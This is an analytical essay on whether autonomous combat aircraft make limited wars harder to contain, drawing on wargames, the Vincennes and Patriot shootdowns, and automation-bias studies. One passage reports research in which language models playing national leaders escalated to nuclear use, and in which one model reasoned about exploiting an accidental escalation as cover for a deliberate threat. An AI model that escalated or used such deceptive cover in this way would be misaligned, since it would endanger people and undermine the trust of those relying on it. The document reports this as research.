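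If the BBC's account is right, fear had little to do with the failure. The British aircraft was unarmed and beyond visual range, so a pilot with no instinct for self-preservation could have made the same mistake. Clearer orders would have helped more. Bagwell pointed out that NATO crews use fixed code words, with different terms for unidentified and hostile aircraft. A coded order of the kind Blycha and colleagues propose could go further by making "this is your target" and "you may fire" separate instructions. The chip would then block a launch unless it had received both.

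This is one of the strongest arguments for machine-readable rules, and it applies to crewed aircraft as well. But it covers only how an order is sent, not the judgement behind it. A programmer could also repeat the Russian pilot's mistake by treating the assignment of a target as permission to attack it, and the error would then be in every jet with that software. The two Russian pilots apparently understood the same order differently, and one objected, but only after the first missile had been launched. If a rule had required both to agree before either could launch, his objection could have stopped the launch.

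## Whether autonomous aircraft make a limited war harder to contain

If the Russian missile of September 2022 had killed the British crew, the British government would have had to decide how to respond to an attack that, as far as anyone knows, nobody in Moscow had ordered. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict widens or intensifies without either side's leaders intending it. Letting software decide when to fire could make a mistaken shot more or less likely, speed up the exchange that follows, and change how strongly governments respond. Some of these changes would help contain a war.

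### When opposing systems react to each other

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes a hypothetical crisis in which two countries keep armed swarms close to each other. Each side's software has to react to signs of attack within a split second, because a swarm that waits may lose its aircraft before they can fire. A sudden turn, a malfunction or a glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame could set off the first shot. The other swarm might then return fire before any leader knew a battle had begun.

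Neither country could test this beforehand, because neither has the other's software. Altmann and Sauer give two examples of commercial programs interacting. In April 2011, two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million. On 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs played an essential part in a "flash crash" on the New York Stock Exchange, which ended after automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, calls the military equivalent a "flash war". No authority can stop two air forces the way an exchange can suspend trading.

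Scharre also expects swarm combat to depend more on coordination and reaction speed than on the quality of the aircraft. Each side would then have a reason to remove the pauses in which a person might step in. Michael Horowitz, who now defends limits set before launch, examined the danger in a 2019 article, which GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* describes as being about arms races and the stability of deterrence, including escalation in wartime. He later told a seminar that conventional uses of autonomy might pose a "large risk" to stability in a crisis, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. He said that fighting at machine speed can help a country win sooner but can also make it lose sooner. A leader who fears losing an air force within an hour has a strong reason to strike first. Johnson warns of the same pressure between nuclear-armed states in *Artificial intelligence,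 drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare*.

The comparison with share trading exaggerates the speed of air combat, since a missile needs almost a minute to cover 50 km. But software can return fire as soon as it detects a launch. Whether the exchange grows depends on *r*, the average number of further shots that each shot sets off. If *r* is below one, the exchange dies out after an average of 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) shots, which is two if *r* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *r* is above one, the exchange can keep growing until somebody stops it or the aircraft run out of missiles.

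A commander can lower *r* without the enemy's agreement. State A's order limits its four jets to a total of six missiles, which would end their part in an exchange even if no recall reached them. A could also require the jets to turn away after the first exchange of fire, although this would help an enemy who really was attacking. A tabletop game run by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and the Hoover Institution supports acting alone. Its expert players considered how American uncrewed vehicles could avoid collisions with China's. Breaking Defense reports that they concluded the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China rejected or ignored them.

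Altmann and Sauer doubt that countries would negotiate limits on how their swarms may interact, because the limits would reduce their military capability too much. They also accept that this kind of runaway exchange requires autonomous weapons on both sides. If only one side has them, the other side's pilots and commanders still decide how quickly it responds.

### Fear, anger and false alarms

Supporters of autonomous weapons point out that machines feel no fear, so using them would remove one cause of wrongful first shots. But misunderstanding seems to have mattered more than panic in the Russian launch of 2022 and aboard the USS Gettysburg.

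Fear can also hold people back. Altmann and Sauer recall several false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War. Once, somebody accidentally fed a training tape into an early-warning system, and another time sensors registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missiles. Each time, people checked again and did not retaliate. They had 10 to 30 minutes if the supposed attack was by ballistic missile, and several hours if it was by bomber.

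Those officers had good reason to doubt a warning that would have led them to start a nuclear war. A fighter pilot under attack has less time and more to lose by waiting. Replacing people with software removes this kind of check only where a person would have had time to make it, which includes many of the slower encounters in a limited war but not sudden close ones. People also sometimes waste the time they have, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did before shooting down an Iranian airliner.

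### How small risks add up

Even a low error rate can make a wrongful shot likely over a long war. Suppose A's jets meet other aircraft 20 times a day for 100 days, and each encounter carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a wrongful shot. If the encounters are independent, the chance that all 2,000 pass without one is 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 14 per cent. The chance of at least one wrongful shot is therefore about 86 per cent, and the average number is two.

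| Chance of a wrongful shot per encounter | At least one in 100 encounters | At least one in 500 | At least one in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 86% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |

To keep the risk over the whole war to 5 per cent, A would need an error rate of about one in 39,000. Demonstrating that rate with the usual statistical confidence would take nearly 120,000 test encounters without a wrongful shot.

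The same calculation applies to human pilots. If they shoot wrongly once in 500 such encounters, the chance of at least one wrongful shot during the war is 98 per cent. If they do so once in 5,000, the chance is 33 per cent. Without reliable rates for pilots and software, the calculation gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Both governments still have reason to prepare for a wrongful shot, whether pilots or software make the decision, with a working hotline and an agreed way to investigate and pay compensation.

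The number of wrongful shots depends as much on the number of encounters as on the error rate. Suppose software fired half as many wrongful shots per encounter as pilots do, but A's cheaper jets flew enough extra patrols to have four times as many encounters. A would then fire twice as many wrongful shots as before.

### One mistake in every aircraft

The calculation assumes that an error in one encounter does not make an error in the next more likely, which is doubtful when every jet carries the same software.

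In an extreme case, A's jets make no mistakes except under one kind of jamming. They have a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting it on any given day, and when they do, they fire wrongly in all 20 of that day's encounters. The average over 100 days is still two wrongful shots, but they come 20 at a time on rare days.

| Kind of error | Chance of any wrongful shot in 100 days | What A has to explain if it happens |
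|---|---|---|
| Independent | 86% | Usually one to four shots, on different days |
| One shared flaw | 10% | 20 shots in one day |

Real software would fall somewhere between the two rows. Correlated errors make a war without any wrongful shots more likely, but they also make the worst day much worse.

Governments have repaired the damage from single errors before, as Washington did after American jets strafed a Soviet airfield in 1950. But twenty neutral or retreating aircraft shot down in a day would look like a decision to widen the war. The governments that lost them might act before A's engineers found the fault.

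A shared flaw is also hard to find by repeating the same tests. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) compares this problem in language models to weighing a steak while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale. A hundred weighings give a very precise but wrong answer. The same is true of any program, so A's testers would have to vary the conditions and check the results against something other than the software itself.

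Human errors can also cluster, as they did aboard the Gettysburg and, if press reports are right, over Kuwait. But a confused crew or pilot can usually fire only their own weapons. A commander who can reach a whole fleet of uncrewed jets, however, can ground it after the first wrongful shot, and engineers can then correct every aircraft. If the jets are out of contact, the damage depends on how many missiles they are allowed to fire and how soon that permission expires.

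### Signals that machines miss

Governments that want to keep a war limited have to show each other when they are holding back. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, used a wargame to explore what happens when machines make some of the decisions. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence depends on, especially signals of de-escalation.

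This was a single game in a study that RAND calls exploratory. The players reached unintended escalation by this route, but the game does not show how likely that would be in a real conflict.

The finding about de-escalation is plausible for air combat. Suppose B keeps half its fighters on the ground to show that it is ready to talk. A's diplomats may understand at once, but its autonomous jets would only detect fewer aircraft, and would keep attacking those that entered the box until someone changed their orders. Software could learn to recognise a standard signal, such as a fighter rocking its wings, but governments often improvise their signals.

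Autonomous systems also make it harder to send signals. Players in RAND's game showed resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, but in a real war the enemy might not notice the change. Altmann and Sauer point out that the difference between an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one may be a single checkbox in the software, and the two may look identical from outside. A state would have to announce the change, and its enemy could not check whether the announcement was true.

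If B did believe it, the threat might work better because A's leaders had given up some control. Payne's study of language models, described below, cites an experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) in which automation seemed to make nuclear threats more credible for this reason. But the loss of control also makes the threat harder to withdraw if B backs down at the last minute.

RAND's game also suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because a government shows how much it cares by risking its own people. But the game suggested that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment to an ally.

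Crisis games at CSIS, another Washington think tank, give some reason to doubt that an enemy's AI changes leaders' strategy very much. *Algorithmic Stability* describes the games, from early 2023, which randomly varied how far a rival great power had adopted AI. The variation had no observable effect on strategy, and players generally combined several instruments, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. The games tested how people plan a response to a crisis, which is much slower than an exchange of missiles.

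### What officers do when they lose a drone

The best evidence that uncrewed aircraft can help contain a war concerns how states respond to losing one. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two incidents differed in more than the presence of a crew, so *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) used an experiment to isolate the crew's effect.

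He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly divided them into seven teams of three to five. Each team acted as an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to the same invented crisis, in which a country called Katunia had used a surface-to-air missile to shoot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

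None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike. They preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts or a show of force. All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and two of them also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes anyway, the chance that all three would be in the crewed group was one in 35.

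The discussions suggest why the results differed. Members of the drone teams joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." In a team that had lost a crew, an army colonel said, "The gloves are off." Both groups still argued mostly about deterring the next attack and controlling escalation. Even the teams that chose strikes tried to pick targets where few people would die.

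Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 US military officers, giving them a similar scenario and five possible responses, from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses when the lost aircraft was a drone than when it was crewed. This held even when the crewed aircraft's pilot had been rescued, so the officers were not reacting only to a death.

The samples were American and military, and the teams faced a written scenario instead of an opponent who could respond. Lin-Greenberg also warns that repeated attacks on drones could provoke a stronger response, particularly from a country with few drones.

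Results on remotely piloted drones do not settle the case of autonomous ones. The finding about losses probably applies to both, since nobody is aboard either kind of aircraft. But the Predator in the experiment was unarmed, whereas an autonomous jet belonging to A could wrongly kill one of B's pilots. B's planners would then be in the position of the three teams that lost a crew, and A's lack of casualties would not calm them. They might accept that the software had malfunctioned, or they might think A was blaming a machine for a deliberate attack.

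### The Global Hawk, June 2019

A real case came close to Lin-Greenberg's scenario. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, while the United States said it was over international waters. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian targets that night and then called them off.

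Trump wrote the next day that a general had told him to expect about 150 deaths. He called this "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". He also said that a person aboard would have made "a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyberattack instead.

The World's *ladder theory part i* (2022) concludes that the loss did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. That is probably part of the explanation, but Trump already knew that nobody was aboard when he approved the strikes. By his own account, the absence of a crew affected the outcome only after he compared it with the number of Iranians likely to die. He had hours to change his mind and could still withdraw the order. The case therefore supports both using uncrewed aircraft and keeping retaliation under human control, but it provides no evidence about how an autonomous weapon would behave.

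Iran may have shown a similar preference. One of its commanders said his forces had chosen not to fire at a crewed American patrol aircraft flying near the Global Hawk. If so, the drone's lack of a crew made it a more acceptable target as well as a less serious loss.

### More incidents, each less dangerous

Leaders who know that no crew is at risk may send aircraft where they would not send people. Lin-Greenberg calls this a moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when one bears less of the resulting harm. He expects confrontations to be more frequent but generally less intense, according to Boston University's account of a talk on his book *The Remote Revolution*. The other side may take more risks too. In another of his wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone when they thought the rival would not retaliate.

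According to a book quoted in MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". The ladder is an old image for the steps from diplomatic protest to nuclear war. Extra rungs near the bottom give a government options between protesting and killing people, but they also make the first step easier to take.

Whether the war becomes harder to contain depends on how much the number of incidents rises. Suppose crewed patrols lead to ten serious incidents in a year, each with a 10 per cent chance of widening the war. The chance that at least one does so is 65 per cent. If uncrewed patrols cut the risk per incident to 2 per cent but cause 40 incidents, the overall chance falls to 55 per cent. With 60 incidents, it rises to 70 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how both sides of the argument can be partly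 right, since uncrewed aircraft can make each incident less dangerous while making incidents more frequent.

Altmann and Sauer think that each incident could also become more dangerous once the aircraft are autonomous and work in swarms. Such weapons would spare the attacker's soldiers, cost little and arrive from many directions at once, which would make them hard to defend against. Altmann and Sauer argue that this combination rewards whoever attacks first. Their argument applies better to large numbers of small, cheap drones than to A's four jets, each of which costs millions and carries few missiles.

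### Language models in simulated crises

Some researchers have studied machine escalation by having the language models behind chatbots play national leaders. In the best-known early experiment, by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), eight copies of the same model each ran an invented country. All five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. Developers have since replaced those models several times, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

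A later experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), used newer models and a more elaborate crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

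| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use or worse | Games that reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

The models never chose any of the eight options that gave ground to the opponent. Their mildest action, returning to the starting position, made up 6.9 per cent of their choices. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a time limit and in all of those with one, although Payne notes that the scenarios also differed in other ways.

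Payne's simulation of accidents is the feature most relevant to air combat. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model was told the change was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games, and both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars began with one, after it had already chosen extreme actions. Some models then tried to exploit an accident. Claude reasoned that the opponent might take its accidental escalation for part of a plan, which would give it cover for a deliberate threat. The same uncertainty is a problem for a government whose jet has fired by mistake, because the enemy sees the shot and has to guess the reason.

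League and Dawson got different results in games about a border dispute between two nuclear powers. When the models set their own aims and described their moves freely, they avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks followed once the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran each version only a few times. Their games also differed from Payne's in both the source of the aims and the use of free descriptions instead of a menu, and League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) has since covered arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation.

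The comparison with people is more useful, because a model's aggression means little without a human standard. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts and several language models the same scenario, a confrontation between the United States and China near Taiwan. The players first decided how to use a new autonomous weapon, for instance whether to let it fire automatically or only find targets. They then learned that the president had chosen automatic fire and that a misfire had caused Chinese casualties. The experts and models broadly agreed on the direction of the response. But according to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed.

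Experiments in which language models play statesmen are weak evidence about flight software. The programs that flew the X-62A and the Gripen control an aircraft using sensor data, and they do not process crisis briefings or account for a country's reputation. A model's use of nuclear weapons in a text game therefore gives no estimate of how often an uncrewed fighter would shoot wrongly. The experiments are more relevant to the advice officials might get if they consulted a language model after such a shot.

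League and Dawson's result suggests testing whether flight software will break off a fight it is winning when continuing would be politically harmful. If the rewards used to train a program such as Centaur count only victory and survival, they give it no incentive to do so.

Neither Lin-Greenberg's wargames nor the Taiwan scenario isolates the effect of a machine's decision to kill. Every team in the Taiwan game dealt with a misfire by its own side's autonomous weapon. Researchers could adapt Lin-Greenberg's method by telling every team that an enemy jet had killed one of its pilots and varying only whether a person or a program had decided to shoot.

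## What human approval adds in practice

A government can tell its enemy that a person, not a program, decided to fire, but that means little unless the person weighed the evidence and could have refused. Someone can instead approve a shot because a screen shows the word "hostile" and there is no time to check. People who want a human to decide each engagement assume that approval involves judgement, and so do people who would set limits before launch and keep a supervisor ready to recall the aircraft. Three well-documented shootdowns, in 1988 and 2003, test that assumption. The weapons were ship and ground defences, but their crews, like fighter pilots, had to decide whether an approaching aircraft was a threat.

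### Iran Air Flight 655, July 1988

The cruiser USS Vincennes carried Aegis, a radar and computer system that recorded what it detected and what each operator did at the console. So investigators could compare what the crew remembered with what their screens had shown. The main account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The US military was investigating its own ship, and investigators did not have the airliner's flight recorders.

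On the morning of 3 July the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Intelligence had warned of an attack over the American holiday weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. Flight 655 took off from there for Dubai, and the ship detected it 87 km away. About seven minutes later the ship fired. In between, the following happened:

1. An operator labelled the new track "unknown, assumed enemy".
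2. The identification supervisor aimed his IFF equipment at the track near the airfield, but did not move its listening range as the airliner flew on. It picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, probably from an aircraft still on the ground. He announced a possible F-14, and another operator put that label on the ship's large screens.
3. The ship radioed warnings on the military and civil distress frequencies. The airline pilot, busy with the climb and with air traffic control, was probably not listening to the civil one.
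4. An officer saw the aircraft climbing and called out that it might be an airliner. Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.
5. At 37 km, the distance at which he had planned to fire, Rogers waited, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar.
6. From about 28 km an operator repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports.

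The airliner never descended before the missiles hit it. Aegis had recorded a steady climb and an IFF code that airliners use, though military aircraft can send one too. Rogers's air-defence adviser had the correct height on his console but passed on the operator's reports of a descent without looking at it. He later said of his colleagues, "I had no reason to doubt them." Navy medical specialists suggested that the operator was convinced he was tracking an F-14 and had unconsciously distorted new data to fit that belief.

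Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats, while one of his guns was out of action and hard turns threw equipment around the control room.

A rear admiral aboard another ship also agreed to the engagement. He sensibly told Rogers to warn the aircraft first, but he had no usable data link and could not check whether it was an F-14. The admiral relied on the captain, the captain on his adviser and the adviser on the operators, so the admiral's approval added no new evidence.

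The captain of USS Sides, a frigate about 33 km away, recalled judging the same aircraft to be no threat. He considered its course, the lack of fighter radar, past experience and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Members of his crew thought it was carrying pilgrims to Mecca. But the Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading straight for it.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was, because Rogers still faced an unidentified aircraft that ignored his warnings. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

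Fogarty's remark is good evidence that people can make a machine's information worse, but not that Aegis would have decided correctly alone. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. The US Department of Defense inquiry contradicts that account, because Crowe stated that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. It measured height and speed correctly, but somebody still had to infer what was flying. A program that treated every unknown contact as hostile until proved otherwise might have fired too.

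### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American crews made the opposite mistake and accepted a wrong classification from their equipment. On 23 March 2003 a US Army Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the Patriot battery had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

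Patriot's computer classified tracks by features such as speed and flight path, and a descending British Tornado matched its definition of an anti-radiation missile. The crew sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired under rules that allowed self-defence.

Ivor Caplin, then a junior defence minister, summarised the British board of inquiry for Parliament, listing the failure of the Tornado's IFF, the wide criteria in Patriot's software and rules of engagement that gave friendly aircraft too little protection (Caplin, 2004). FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Tornado's crew had apparently seen no sign of the IFF fault. The board also criticised the Patriot crew's training, which had covered generic threats but not how to spot false alarms. It thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the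 jet's path changed.

The battery was operating in what FlightGlobal calls "autonomous mode", which for a Patriot crew means working without a connection to headquarters, not letting the computer fire by itself. Its communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not ask anyone with a wider view of the airspace. They approved the shot with little information except the system's classification, which they were supposed to be checking.

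On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The operators again believed they were facing an enemy missile. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had kept launchers on standby so that a person had to act before one could fire. According to Paul Scharre's later account, an officer who saw a missile track ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, and the system fired because it was still in automatic mode. If this account is right, the officer's order released the missiles even though the officer had not decided to shoot.

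The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. The army trained them this way because operators have very little time to question it when a ballistic missile is approaching. But it then sent crews prepared for ballistic missile attacks to operate where many friendly aircraft were flying.

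### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both by giving an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain.

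Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by visible features and practised for five rounds. They then had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, they received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as thoroughly tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could then keep or change their answer.

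How often participants switched after AI advice depended on their knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for those with the least background, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

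Switching was sometimes the right choice, because the advice was sometimes correct. The average participant had identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone with that accuracy may reasonably follow advice from a well-tested system. The experiment provides better evidence that experience changes trust than it does of how often a trained operator would approve a wrong shot.

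Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for differences between the groups.

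The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of their practice answers right, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The adjusted comparison accounts for this and still favours the cadets, though it cannot show that military training was the reason. The cadets also switched more often when they read that the adviser, human or AI, was well tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when they read that it was still in testing (4.6 per cent).

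Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, but these figures are weak evidence on algorithm aversion, meaning whether officers distrust good software. The study's 236 cadets, five easier rounds and four-in-nine chance of AI advice would give about 524 trials, almost exactly the 516 in the analysis. The analysis therefore seems to include trials in which cadets were right the first time, agreed with the advice and had nothing to change.

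None of the cadets faced danger, noise or competing tasks. *Stop Saying "AI"*, by Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), warns that criticisms of one military system may not apply to another, and the same is true of reassuring results. Studies of working air-defence crews would be more useful than another survey of students.

Better software can also make its users less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Rarity itself also makes errors harder to spot. In a 2005 laboratory search task modelled on baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. A person approving a very good classifier's decisions is looking for errors that occur even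 less often than that.

### How many aircraft one person can supervise

Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can supervise by dividing the time a machine can safely go without attention by the time each intervention takes, then adding one. If an uncrewed jet can safely fly unattended for four minutes and each intervention takes 30 seconds, one person can supervise 240 ÷ 30 + 1 = 9 jets. The formula assumes that no two jets need attention at the same time.

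In experiments, the number of machines one person can supervise varies widely with the task. In a 2007 study by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, people redirecting simulated cruise missiles in flight managed 12 about as well as eight, but did worse with 16. Their performance also fell once they were busy for more than about 70 per cent of the time. Julie Adams and colleagues later studied people who each directed more than 100 drones and ground robots in DARPA exercises, and estimated that they were overloaded for only about 3 per cent of the time. Those supervisors sent groups of machines to search and surround buildings, and did not have to judge whether each machine might kill someone.

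Requests to fire can overlap, so waiting times increase well before a supervisor is fully occupied. The table assumes that requests arrive at random but keeps the earlier figures, with each jet making one request every five minutes on average and a proper assessment taking 30 seconds. The last column uses the earlier closing speed of 530 metres a second.

| Jets per supervisor | Share of time busy | Average time to an answer | Distance closed meanwhile |
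|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 36 seconds | 19 km |
| 5 | 50% | 45 seconds | 24 km |
| 7 | 70% | 65 seconds | 34 km |
| 9 | 90% | 165 seconds | 87 km |

With ten or more jets, the queue grows without limit, and the supervisor has to either leave aircraft waiting under threat or spend less time on each request. With a swarm of 100, the supervisor has three seconds per request. That is enough time to read a label and press a button, but not to look for a reason to doubt the label, so even a conscientious supervisor's approval becomes a formality.

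A supervisor's workload depends more on the number of doubtful contacts than on the number of aircraft, so one person could watch 50 jets in a quiet period but be overwhelmed by three in a battle.

Armies have a strong incentive to use fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that, using the targeting software Maven, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The smaller staff also leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

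*Meaningful human command* accepts that supervisors can't manage every action as the number of machines per person rises, and proposes that they command instead of control. "Command" describes their work more accurately than "individual approval" does. Commanding also moves most of the judgement back to the orders written before launch, which don't cover every situation.

### What real judgement requires

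The person deciding needs enough uninterrupted time. Rogers nominally had nearly four minutes, but Crist estimated that he actually had less than one minute to decide.

The person approving a shot also needs evidence that did not come through the system or colleague whose conclusion they are checking. The admiral who approved the Vincennes's shot had no such evidence, and neither did the isolated Patriot crew. A controller's unbroken track or a camera picture might have helped them, but a second screen showing the same classification would not have.

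Officers must be able to use their authority to refuse in practice. An officer who holds fire must not be punished merely because the refusal later leads to losses, and a junior who objects must be able to stop the process long enough for someone to check. Aboard the USS Vincennes, an officer suggested that the approaching aircraft might be an airliner, but the captain only raised a hand in acknowledgement, and the ship went on to shoot the airliner down.

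Training should include false alarms as well as attacks, because a crew that has only practised against attacks learns to treat every alarm as real. Fogarty recommended missile exercises in which some of the incoming drones fly like airliners and send civil codes.

Finally, the system has to show how uncertain its identification is and why. The Vincennes's large screens displayed the label "F-14" but could not display height. A better display would have shown that the label was based on one brief military reply, while the continuous civil code and the steady climb suggested a civilian aircraft. A figure alone, such as "96 per cent hostile", is less useful because the operator cannot check the evidence behind it.

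How far each person can meet these conditions depends on where they sit:

| Condition | Pilot on the scene | Remote operator of one jet | Supervisor of many jets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Little in a close fight, and the pilot must also fly | The same, less the link delay, but without personal danger | Shrinks as requests arrive together |
| Independent evidence | Own sensors, and sight at short range | Good if the link carries images and reports from elsewhere | Often only the software's summary |
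| Authority to refuse | Strong, since the pilot releases the missile | Strong if the jet waits for an answer | Weak if silence means consent or refusals cause a backlog |
| Training | Years of flying and practice intercepts | Can match a pilot's, without the experience of flying there | Must cover software faults and dividing attention |
| Visible uncertainty | Can compare the label with raw sensor data | Depends on what the link sends | Depends almost entirely on the display |

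When the target is only a radar track, a remote operator with a working link may judge better than the pilot, because the operator can consult a colleague and is not facing an incoming missile. A supervisor of many jets is in the weakest position on most counts, though an air force can improve that position by assigning each supervisor fewer jets or by making the jets hold fire when approval requests accumulate.

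### What a human check is worth

Advocates of delegation can reasonably conclude from these cases that a person who only repeats the machine's classification adds delay and no safety. Frank Kendall's warning that a human in the loop will lose applies fully to that person. Such approval can also hide who is responsible. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

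Defenders of human control can answer that the same cases show how to improve it. Commanders could have connected the Patriot battery to headquarters and trained its crew on false alarms, and designers could have shown aircraft altitude on the Vincennes's screens. Removing the operators would have left Patriot's bad criteria in place with nobody to question them.

As a rough calculation, suppose software recommends 1,000 shots, of which 20 are wrong. A person who approves all of them prevents no harm. An attentive person with independent evidence stops 16 of the wrong shots but also refuses 98 of the 980 correct ones. If each refused correct shot leads to the loss of an aircraft, this person's check does more harm than good unless a wrong shot is more than about six times as harmful as that loss. If it is 100 times as harmful, the figure used earlier for a shot that might widen a war, the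 check prevents about 16 times as much harm as it causes.

The figures are invented, and refusing a shot often does no harm because the aircraft turns away. Even so, the figures support the defenders' remedy in a limited war, though in an all-out war they justify the advocates' impatience.

### Why human and machine error rates are hard to compare

Kendall's later test, that a machine should decide once it does so better than a person, requires an error rate for each, but wrongful shots are too rare to make those rates easy to measure. Suppose crews fire wrongly in one of every 10,000 doubtful encounters and software in one of every 20,000. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical confidence, testers would need about 450,000 encounters for each, with nearly 70 wrongful shots in total. No government could run that many encounters outside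 a simulator, and a simulator reproduces only the kinds of confusion its designers thought of.

The error rate also depends on what counts as an opportunity for error. According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions during the 2003 invasion in a region with 60 Patriot units, which created millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. Measured against those observations, two shootdowns is a tiny rate. But the Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft.

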